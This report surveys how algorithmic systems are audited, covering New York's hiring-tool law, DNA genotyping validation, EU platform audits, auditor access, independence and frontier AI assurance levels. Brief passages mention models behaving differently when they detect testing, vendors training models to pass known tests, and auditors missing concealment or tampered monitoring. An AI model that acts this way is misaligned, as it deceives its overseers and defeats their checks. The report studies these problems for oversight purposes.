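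The department had received two complaints in two years. When it checked 32 companies, it found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's article. The low number of complaints doesn't show that applicants were satisfied, because an applicant can complain only if she knows that software ranked her, and often she can find out only from the notice that the employer failed to post. The gap between one and 17 is more informative, because it suggests that anyone who looked carefully could have seen many of the violations. But these were failures to follow the rules on audits and notices, so they don't show how many of the tools were biased.

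The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Most of the initiatives the law firm names concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, so it is not yet clear how much of these resources will go to overseeing hiring tools.

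Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has instead required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer can't satisfy that prohibition by publishing a number. But someone has to detect the discrimination before the law can be enforced, and applicants in Illinois may have even less data to go on than those in New York.

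### DNA software in criminal trials

When several people have touched an object, a swab from it may contain a mixture of their DNA. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well a suspect's profile fits the mixture. It produces a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA findings if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if somebody else did instead. A ratio of 1,000 means the findings are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not. STRmix is one of the two leading programs. In March 2025 its makers reported that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

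A laboratory must itself validate the software before using it in casework, to find out which kinds of sample it handles acceptably, such as how many contributors a mixture can have before the results become unreliable. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with published standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

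The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published one of those standards, ASB 018, in 2020. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) asked whether a validation study could comply with it and still be inadequate. They treated such studies as audits and analysed the five they could find in a public repository, which totalled more than 280 pages. All five concerned STRmix, and they came from four laboratories, in New York City, Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida.

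The researchers extracted every requirement in the standard that used the word "shall". They read ambiguous wording as permissively as possible, then searched each report for any passage that could satisfy it. For instance, the standard requires samples that suit the software's intended use, and the researchers accepted any statement in a report that the samples were suitable. By this test all five reports complied, including three that laboratories had completed before the standard existed. The researchers then compared the reports with the standard's apparent intent, and all five fell short.

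They traced the shortfall to the way the standard is written:

| Feature of the standard | Example | What a laboratory can do and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Vague verbs | Studies must "address" accuracy | Report results without stating what would be acceptable |
| Related requirements kept apart | Measuring errors and evaluating analysts' inputs are separate items | Measure errors with perfect inputs |
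| Missing steps | Samples must represent the laboratory's intended casework, but it need not define that casework | Declare its own samples representative |
| Undefined terms | Studies should determine "limitations" | Never rule out any type of sample |
| Unassigned tasks | Many requirements name nobody responsible | Let the software's developer do part of the study |

The separation of errors from inputs may be the most dangerous of these. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a mixture, and a wrong number can distort the result. In one of New York's studies, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. The Maryland and Palm Beach studies gave the software the correct number, which nobody knows in a real case, so their error rates leave out the effect of analysts' wrong estimates.

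The standard requires only "sufficient" studies, and the laboratories also did very different amounts of testing. New York tested 40 five-person mixtures and Maryland tested 17. If each mixture counts as one independent test, passing all 17 would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 16%, and passing all 40 with about 7%. To check whether repeated runs gave similar answers, Maryland used one four-person sample and New York used eight samples.

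None of the reports used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample, though Colorado's advised caution. In Maryland's tests, the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and wrongly linked up to 1.3% of other people to a sample, and the report concluded that the software had performed "as expected". New York's report argued that a trained analyst would recognise and correct certain errors, but it didn't test whether analysts do.

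The researchers assessed only five of the roughly 100 reports they estimate exist, and of those five only Maryland's claimed to follow ASB 018. They deliberately read the standard permissively to find out how little it could require, and a strict assessor might have failed some of the reports. Two of the researchers also testify regularly as expert witnesses in cases that involve this software, which gives them unusual knowledge and perhaps strong views. Their work shows that a judge learns very little about a study's quality from hearing that it "complies with ASB 018", though it doesn't show that STRmix gave a wrong answer in any trial.

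### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify. Article 34 requires each one to assess the systemic risks it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. At least once a year, it must also hire an independent auditor to check whether it complies with the Act, and publish the auditor's report.

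For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but should improve something, and "negative" if it did not comply. An auditor without enough evidence can issue a disclaimer instead. If the conclusion is "positive with comments" or "negative", the auditor recommends changes and, where relevant, a timetable, as Google explains in its response to its second audit. The platform must then publish what it will do or why it refuses.

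Auditors also give an overall opinion, which is negative if any single conclusion is negative, so nearly every service fails. In the first round, in 2024, all of the 19 services except Wikipedia had at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, KPMG counted 19 negative overall opinions, one positive (the pornography site Stripchat) and one positive with comments (Snapchat), with Facebook and Instagram treated separately.

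The conclusions on individual duties look much better. KPMG (2026) found that the positive share rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it was partly assessing its own profession's work. Its three shares add up to 100% in each round, so they exclude the duties on which auditors gave no conclusion, including some of the most important ones.

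### Duties without benchmarks

Some of the Act's duties are easy to check, such as keeping the documents behind a risk assessment. Others have no agreed measure, including how thoroughly a platform must assess a risk to public debate and how far it must reduce one. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly dealt with this by checking procedures. They asked whether the platform had a documented process and had matched each risk with a countermeasure, and they mostly recommended clearer policies and better paperwork.

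The European Commission's detailed regulation on audits bases the audit criteria on the platform's own internal benchmarks, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*. The final text dropped any suggestion that auditors should substitute their own criteria, although they can still comment on a weak benchmark. Auditors and platforms had both asked for this change, and Deloitte is one of those auditors.

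Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, rejects this reading. He argues that the Act tells auditors to assess compliance with the law, so they have to interpret it, even if different auditors reach different answers at first. In the reports on Facebook, the accounting firm EY instead copied the legal text and added Facebook's own definitions. Its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. The reports do show what those definitions were. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook took that to mean seven violations in a year, followed by a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but EY had no criterion for calling it too lenient.

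Auditors were just as cautious about algorithms. EY compared YouTube's code with its public description of how it recommends videos and found that the main factors matched. But it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. So the audits didn't examine whether recommendations push people towards harmful videos, a concern that is one of the main reasons for the Act.

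The audits had the largest gaps where the Commission was already investigating a platform, which is where there was most reason for concern. In those cases, EY, KPMG and other firms followed guidance from their industry group and gave no conclusion, on the grounds that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. For Facebook, EY skipped 14 provisions, including the main parts of Articles 34 and 35. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act, and Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

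Auditors could reach conclusions despite an open investigation, as FTI Consulting did in the first audit of X, formerly Twitter. FTI was the only auditor to give negative marks on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's proposals, partly because the Commission might disagree with them, and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. Changing auditors is legal, and other EU rules even require it from time to time to protect independence, but BDO, which belonged to the industry group, withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

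### What later rounds changed

In July 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on protecting minors, which helped to settle what the duty meant and gave auditors something more definite to check. Under the guidelines, for example, asking users to state their own age is not enough. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their procedures with these guidelines, which they hadn't done the year before. Pornhub again refused to check the age of everyone who visits its site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but the two ratings did not make the company comply.

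The audits have also grown in scope. Platforms that signed the EU's code on disinformation now have their commitments under it audited, and in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Its auditor will then have to decide whether to give an opinion on a language model, after two rounds in which most auditors declined to give one on recommendation software.

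On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had neither properly assessed nor sufficiently reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. EY had given no conclusion on these same duties in the first round of audits. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission had opened the case in April 2024, and an auditor willing to judge the first assessment could have raised the problem about two years before the preliminary finding.

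### Comparing the three cases

| | Hiring tools in New York | DNA software | Very large platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the audit covers | The employer | The laboratory | The Commission and the Act, though auditors skip some duties |
| Criteria | A fixed calculation with no pass mark | A list of topics to address | General legal duties, measured by the platform's own benchmarks |
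| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | Voluntary, with five reports in the public repository | All reports, with some redactions |
| Who can act on the result | A city department, with small fines | A judge, who can exclude the evidence | The Commission, with fines of up to 6% of turnover |

New York has the most precise metric of the three but the weakest control over who has to use it. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can't decide that it is exempt, but its auditor may have nothing definite to measure. In the DNA cases, a judge can impose an immediate sanction by keeping the result from the jury, but this depends on a defence lawyer knowing enough to challenge a technical report that may not be public.

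Better metrics would fix some of these failures. Instead of using the median, New York could measure how often each group reaches the part of the list that recruiters read, and require a range of possible ratios when data on sex or race are missing. Laboratories could report error rates for each type of sample, using the analysts' own estimates of how many people contributed to it. The guidelines on minors show that even a non-binding benchmark can give a platform's auditor a stronger basis for a negative verdict.

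A better metric would not have produced a verdict on X in the second round, because BDO gave none on the duties under investigation. It also wouldn't bring in the employers that have decided Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them, and it might even lead more employers to decide this. If the city set a pass mark of 0.80, an employer whose tool scored 0.70 would have a stronger reason to consider the tool out of scope. The city would first have to make employers declare whether they use such a tool and, if they consider it exempt, why. Gerchick and colleagues recommend central registers for future audit laws. If the register also held these declarations, a missing entry would be evidence of a violation.

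Some of the DNA reports used reasonable metrics, but the laboratories did not act on the results. Maryland measured how often the software missed a true contributor and found a rate of up to 16%. It had not decided before the test what rate would require the laboratory to stop using the software on that kind of sample.

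## What stops an auditor from reaching a reliable verdict?

Even with a good metric and a threshold fixed in advance, an auditor may not reach a reliable verdict. The client may withhold evidence or replace an auditor who reports bad news. The auditor may not understand the evidence, and the system may change before anyone reads the report.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. The paper distinguishes this from transparency and explainability because auditability depends on the company's records as much as on the software. If a vendor published a clear description of its CV-ranking tool but deleted last year's logs, nobody could check how the tool treated that year's applicants. In the studies the paper reviews, developers often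 treat documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry.

### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. For the CV tool, she could submit two CVs that differ only in a two-year career gap and compare their rankings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because the outputs come from the system itself, whatever kind of model it uses.

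*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains why queries alone are not enough. An AI system has far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A CV with only 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million possible versions. If a CV-screening tool marks down career gaps only for people with foreign degrees, the auditor may never try that combination. She also can't tell whether a fault lies in the model or in a filter in front of it. A vendor that knows her test CVs can correct the tool's answers to those without fixing the rest.

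White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. With gradients, she can search directly for CVs that make the tool fail instead of trying them one by one. She can also look for signs that the tool infers applicants' sex from their hobbies, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it has abilities that don't show in its usual behaviour. Grey-box access gives her only some of this information.

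Even with a complete copy of the model, an auditor wouldn't learn that the vendor had trained it on one employer's past hiring decisions. She would also need "outside-the-box" access, which Casper and colleagues define as access to code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

| Access | What the auditor could do with the CV tool | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Compare the rankings of matched CVs | Faults in combinations that nobody tries |
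| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as probabilities | Most of the calculation |
| White-box | Search for failing inputs and study how the tool represents applicants | Where the training data came from |
| Outside-the-box | Read the code, the training records and internal test results | Anything the vendor didn't record |
| Staff interviews | Ask why a manager accepted a known risk | What staff don't know or won't say |

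Interviews may matter more than their place at the bottom of the table suggests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

Companies object that deeper access puts their trade secrets and security at risk. The concern is serious because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the lower risk as an advantage of black-box access, and asks in which contexts an audit needs anything stronger. Casper and colleagues reply that precautions can reduce the risk. For example, auditors can run any analysis on a model through an interface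 that doesn't let them copy its weights, or work in a secure room under a contract with penalties for leaks.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies planning a merger already share secrets through "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where those files would give them a conflict of interest. The organisation OpenMined has tried a technical version with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which secure hardware protects both the model and the tests. The tests need protection because a company that can see them can train its model to pass them. So far the technical version has covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

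How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor checking whether the CV tool shortlists women less often than men needs the logs and the applicants' sex, and the weights would add little. Queries are much too weak to show why it does, or to support a claim that a model can't do something dangerous. Casper and colleagues ask that audit reports at least state what access the auditor had. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

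### When the client chooses and pays

A vendor that pays for its own audit can hire a different auditor next year. This can affect the verdict even if nobody falsifies anything, because the auditor might accept a convenient cut-off or a weak explanation of why data on sex are missing. A fee that doesn't depend on the result only partly solves the problem, because the auditor still wants the next contract. The problem is worse when the auditor also sells the client other services. According to Brundage and colleagues, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm audited work it had helped to design.

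The best experimental evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India, where certain plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year randomised trial in 473 plants. One group went on choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed three things:

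- **Assignment:** they allocated auditors to plants at random.
- **Pay:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and, in the second year, extra pay for accurate readings.
- **Back-checks:** independent engineers returned to some of the plants to repeat the measurements.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest auditors. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

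AI auditors probably face much the same temptation to please a paying client, but the remedy would be harder to copy. A back-check works when a second person can repeat the measurement and compare it with a clear limit. New York's hiring audits come close to this, since another auditor could recalculate the impact ratio from the same logs. But auditors who disagree about whether an online platform has done enough to protect public debate have no comparable measurement to repeat. Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors who can do each other's work. The trial tested the changes mainly as a package, so a regulator that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on the same result.

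Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, customers, and funds financed by a regulator or an industry levy. An insurer that covers discrimination claims against the CV vendor would want to know the real risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model because the evidence is so limited, but they consider the question urgent.

Another safeguard is to limit an auditor's dependence on any one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be eleven companies at the leading edge of AI that want an audit, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors take on other work.

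Close access to a company can also weaken an auditor's independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to what the company's own risk teams have and a right to publish their findings. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators might help, although each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

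Amodei also wanted Anthropic to be able to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Someone has to decide what qualifies for removal, and Edwards expects that decision to be political and commercial. An outside arbitrator with access to the full text could make it instead.

Ties to a movement can raise suspicion about an evaluator, just as money and friendship can. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI. Such ties don't show that an evaluation is wrong, but evaluators should disclose them for the same reason they should disclose financial interests.

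### Too few qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI employ only a few hundred people full-time. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known non-profits in the field, had roughly 21–50 and 15–20 staff respectively, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Many more people work in conventional security testing, but they don't necessarily know how to test a language model.

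Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, since otherwise part of the work goes unexamined. For the CV tool, that might mean a machine-learning engineer, a data specialist and somebody who knows how recruiters use rankings. Few auditing firms employ all three. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. To keep the lead from becoming a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, they suggest that the lead sign the findings personally, a practice that improved results in financial auditing.

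Accreditation would help buyers identify competent firms, but the ISO/IEC 42006 requirements for certifiers don't include a test of whether someone can find a fault in a model. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for auditors of advanced AI, with endorsements for specialities and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They base that body on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The board's inspections have repeatedly found auditors who followed procedures without enough attention to detail, so oversight detects some box-ticking but doesn't prevent it.

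Strict entry requirements would also shrink a field that is already too small. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models seems to allow for this, since companies that sign it should obtain outside evaluations as far as they can find qualified evaluators. That is sensible for now, but a company that doesn't want an evaluation can easily claim that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Registering applicants and publishing how many companies each audit firm can take on would make that claim easier to check.

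### Researchers nobody invited

Journalists, academics and campaigners sometimes audit a system without asking its owner. ProPublica's investigation of the COMPAS risk scores is the best-known example. These outside auditors don't depend on the owner for fees and can choose their own questions. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, argued that proposals for AI audits had neglected what outsiders need to take part effectively. They compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and concluded that audits are unlikely to make anyone accountable without well-designed institutions around them.

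One of those conditions is legal protection. Suppose a researcher wants to send an employer that uses the tool a set of made-up CVs, half of which show a career gap. The website's terms may prohibit false applications. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics who planned a similar test of hiring websites feared prosecution under the US law against computer hacking. In 2020 a federal district court decided that breaking a website's terms would not by itself be a crime under that law. But the ruling came from a single lower court, and it doesn't prevent a company from blocking researchers, as Facebook did in 2021 when it closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site.

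*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to commit to not taking legal action against researchers or suspending their accounts for good-faith safety research. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) went further and proposed standard forms for reporting faults and a system for passing the reports to everyone affected. Such a system would matter for hiring, because a fault in one language model could affect every CV tool built on it.

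Companies have a fair reason to want conditions on protection for uninvited researchers. False job applications waste recruiters' time and could take interview places from real applicants, and a criminal could claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues would protect only researchers who follow established good practice. For a hiring test, that could mean submitting a small number of applications, withdrawing them before the interview stage, and reporting privately to the vendor before publication. Even with full protection, uninvited researchers can usually only submit inputs and read outputs, so they can't replace auditors who see the company's records.

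### Certificates that go stale

Retraining the CV tool or using it for a new kind of job can make an audit out of date. If the tool runs on another company's language model, that company can also change the model without the vendor or the employer knowing. Even if the model stays the same, a new instruction or a looser filter can change the rankings. Brundage and colleagues report that models have changed while evaluators were testing them, and that some providers substitute weaker versions without notice when their servers are busy.

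Under one proposal, a certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and how customers use the system, and would become invalid when any of them changed. An auditor might examine management once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the system's behaviour the rest of the time.

Suspending a certificate after a material change requires a definition of material change, and nobody has agreed on one for AI. If every bug fix suspends a CV-ranking tool's certificate, employers will soon ignore suspensions. If only a completely new model counts, the vendor can alter the tool step by step until it has little in common with the certified version. A practical rule might combine named events, such as a new supplier, with a measured limit, such as a certain share of test CVs changing position in the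 ranking.

Continuous auditing means checking risks and controls all the time, largely with software, instead of at fixed intervals. Unlike continuous monitoring, which managers do for their own purposes, it gives assurance to somebody other than the people who run the system. Both depend on what developers choose to log.

*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 GitHub projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Their code called one of 20 specialised libraries in 5,733 places. Privacy accounted for 5,120 of these calls (89.3%) and fairness for only 118 (2.1%). In a sample of 382 developer discussions, 31 dealt with responsible AI. The projects often logged model accuracy, but not the results of fairness, privacy or explanation methods.

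From this, Foalem and colleagues drew up a list of what developers should record. It includes fairness between groups and between individuals, the settings that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person, and SHAP values, whose reliability other researchers dispute. The count of library calls is a rough measure, since one privacy library may need many more calls than a fairness library. Only 22 practitioners, 0.8% of those approached, answered the survey used to check the list. The evidence that developers fail to log fairness results is therefore stronger than the evidence that this is the right list.

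A useful log for the CV tool would record the version, the cut-off, how many men and women applied and passed, how many applicants didn't state their sex, and how often recruiters overruled the ranking. The data on sex would have to be stored where the people who make hiring decisions can't see it, which costs money and creates its own privacy risk.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose software tests each month whether men and women pass at different rates, with a 5% chance of an alarm when there is no real difference. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

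1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Lowering the monthly chance of a false alarm to about 0.4% brings the yearly chance back to about 5%, but a real problem then takes longer to detect. Someone has to decide how to balance false alarms against slower detection before monitoring starts, because a vendor that has just received an alarm will be tempted to call it false.

### Why a test list covers so little of a general-purpose model

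The CV tool does one job, so an auditor can write a reasonable list of tests for it. But an employer that buys a general-purpose assistant may use it to rank CVs this week, interview candidates next week and write rejection letters after that. The model's supplier may not know about any of these uses. If the assistant works as an agent, it carries out tasks in several steps with other software, and with ten possible actions at each of six steps, it could take a million different routes.

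Testing each component of an AI system separately isn't enough for a reliable verdict, because components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. For example, an assistant might rank CVs fairly and search the web accurately, but an employer who combines the two could end up with an agent that finds photographs of an applicant's pregnancy and then ranks her lower. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem with misuse, where someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and spreads them across several accounts. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a good result may not reflect their behaviour in ordinary use.

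Security specialists deal with open-ended systems by hiring skilled people to attack them. The testers look for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones, and the developer fixes what they find. This covers more ground than a checklist, but it depends heavily on the testers' skill, and someone with more time might find a worse failure than any they found. Auditors could also examine samples of real use, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit laboratory Transluce, told Krywko that random samples don't let you anticipate new problems.

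An auditor can still reach a useful conclusion if it is narrow enough. If the auditor reports that "four testers spent three weeks trying to make the assistant use health information in its rankings, and failed," an employer can see what the auditor looked for and how hard. The employer wouldn't learn this from "the assistant is safe," which no amount of testing could establish.

### Assurance levels for the leading developers

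In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Miles Brundage says AI companies "kind of write their own rules" for outside assessment. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, where he led policy research, and later founded the non-profit AVERI to promote outside audits. With AVERI staff and researchers from many other organisations, he proposed a system for auditing frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

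The proposal covers whole companies because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. A developer's public chatbot may have strong safeguards while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Its website may be secure while a thief could reach the servers that hold its models. Auditors would therefore examine AI systems, computing hardware and management together. They would state how confident they are using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

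| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a system and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals, extensive documents and interviews | Careless practice and selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
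| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

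A higher level means more confidence in the conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with little doubt that a developer's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions wouldn't call this an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-year, and considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

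The scale is useful because it makes auditors state what they have not ruled out. But nobody has yet shown that an AAL-2 audit catches more faults than an AAL-1 audit, which the planted-fault studies described earlier could test. Brundage and colleagues also call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for them.

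As of January 2026, no outside assessment had gone beyond AAL-1. The paper's main example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR saw a related unredacted document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Some METR employees co-wrote the paper, so its classification of the review isn't fully independent. Most evaluators had much less access, often only what any customer has, and rarely had more than a few weeks. They almost never saw training data. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture, and of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release.

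In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, but found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that by the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

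On 29 September, the White House published an accord in which AI companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The gap she describes is real, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

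In December, the accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could apparently keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for a few weeks of black-box tests.

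## Who should set the metrics?

An auditor with full access and no stake in the result still needs someone to decide what to measure and what result is acceptable. A Canadian safety rule for soft toys specifies both. An inspector holds a sample of the toy's outer fabric at 45 degrees and applies a flame. The toy fails if the fabric ignites within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives this rule as an example of the technical detail that AI regulation lacks.

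To make the rule, someone decided that toys should be slow to burn, someone designed the test, and someone chose the limits of one second and seven seconds. Hardly anyone disputes the first decision, and the second is mostly engineering. Choosing the limits also takes engineering, but it means deciding how much extra cost toymakers should bear to reduce the risk to children.

All three are harder for the CV tool. Deciding which qualities matter includes deciding whether the tool may count a career gap against a parent, which testing can't settle. Measuring those qualities takes statistical skill and knowledge of how recruiters use rankings, but fairness metrics conflict, so choosing one also means deciding which mistakes count most. Setting the threshold means weighing harm to applicants against cost to employers.

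Whoever makes one of these decisions can undermine the others. A legislature could require an impact ratio of at least 0.80, but a vendor free to choose the cut-off could still meet it with a biased ranking.

### Standards bodies

TechNet, a technology trade association, urged California in 2025 to build on "established, globally respected standards-setting bodies" such as ISO instead of creating new organisations. The California Chamber of Commerce argued in 2026 that these bodies can bring together thousands of specialists, in separate committees for each field, to reach a consensus. They also work across borders, so a vendor that follows an international standard may not have to redesign its tests for every country.

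Standards bodies have a good record with physical products, but Hadfield and Clark use that history to explain why the same approach doesn't suit AI. Engineers in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries agreed on standards for screw threads, steel rails and the electrical resistance of telegraph equipment. In 1836, after steam boilers on American riverboats had exploded and killed passengers, the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for them. Everybody agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, so engineers could settle the rest. But people don't agree on how much a hiring tool may disadvantage women or parents, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to decide it.

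Hadfield and Clark give the example of ISO/IEC's technical report on bias, which treats discrimination as something to measure with statistics. Courts treat discrimination as a legal question, with statistics as one kind of evidence, and the judges, juries and regulators who decide it are ultimately accountable to the public. Hadfield and Clark call the transfer of such questions to private committees a "democratic deficit".

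In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) expected most companies to follow the harmonised standards, and concluded that standardisation was probably "where the real rule-making" would happen. Even a technical safety standard contains value choices, such as how much risk is acceptable when the evidence is uncertain. Yet the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards.

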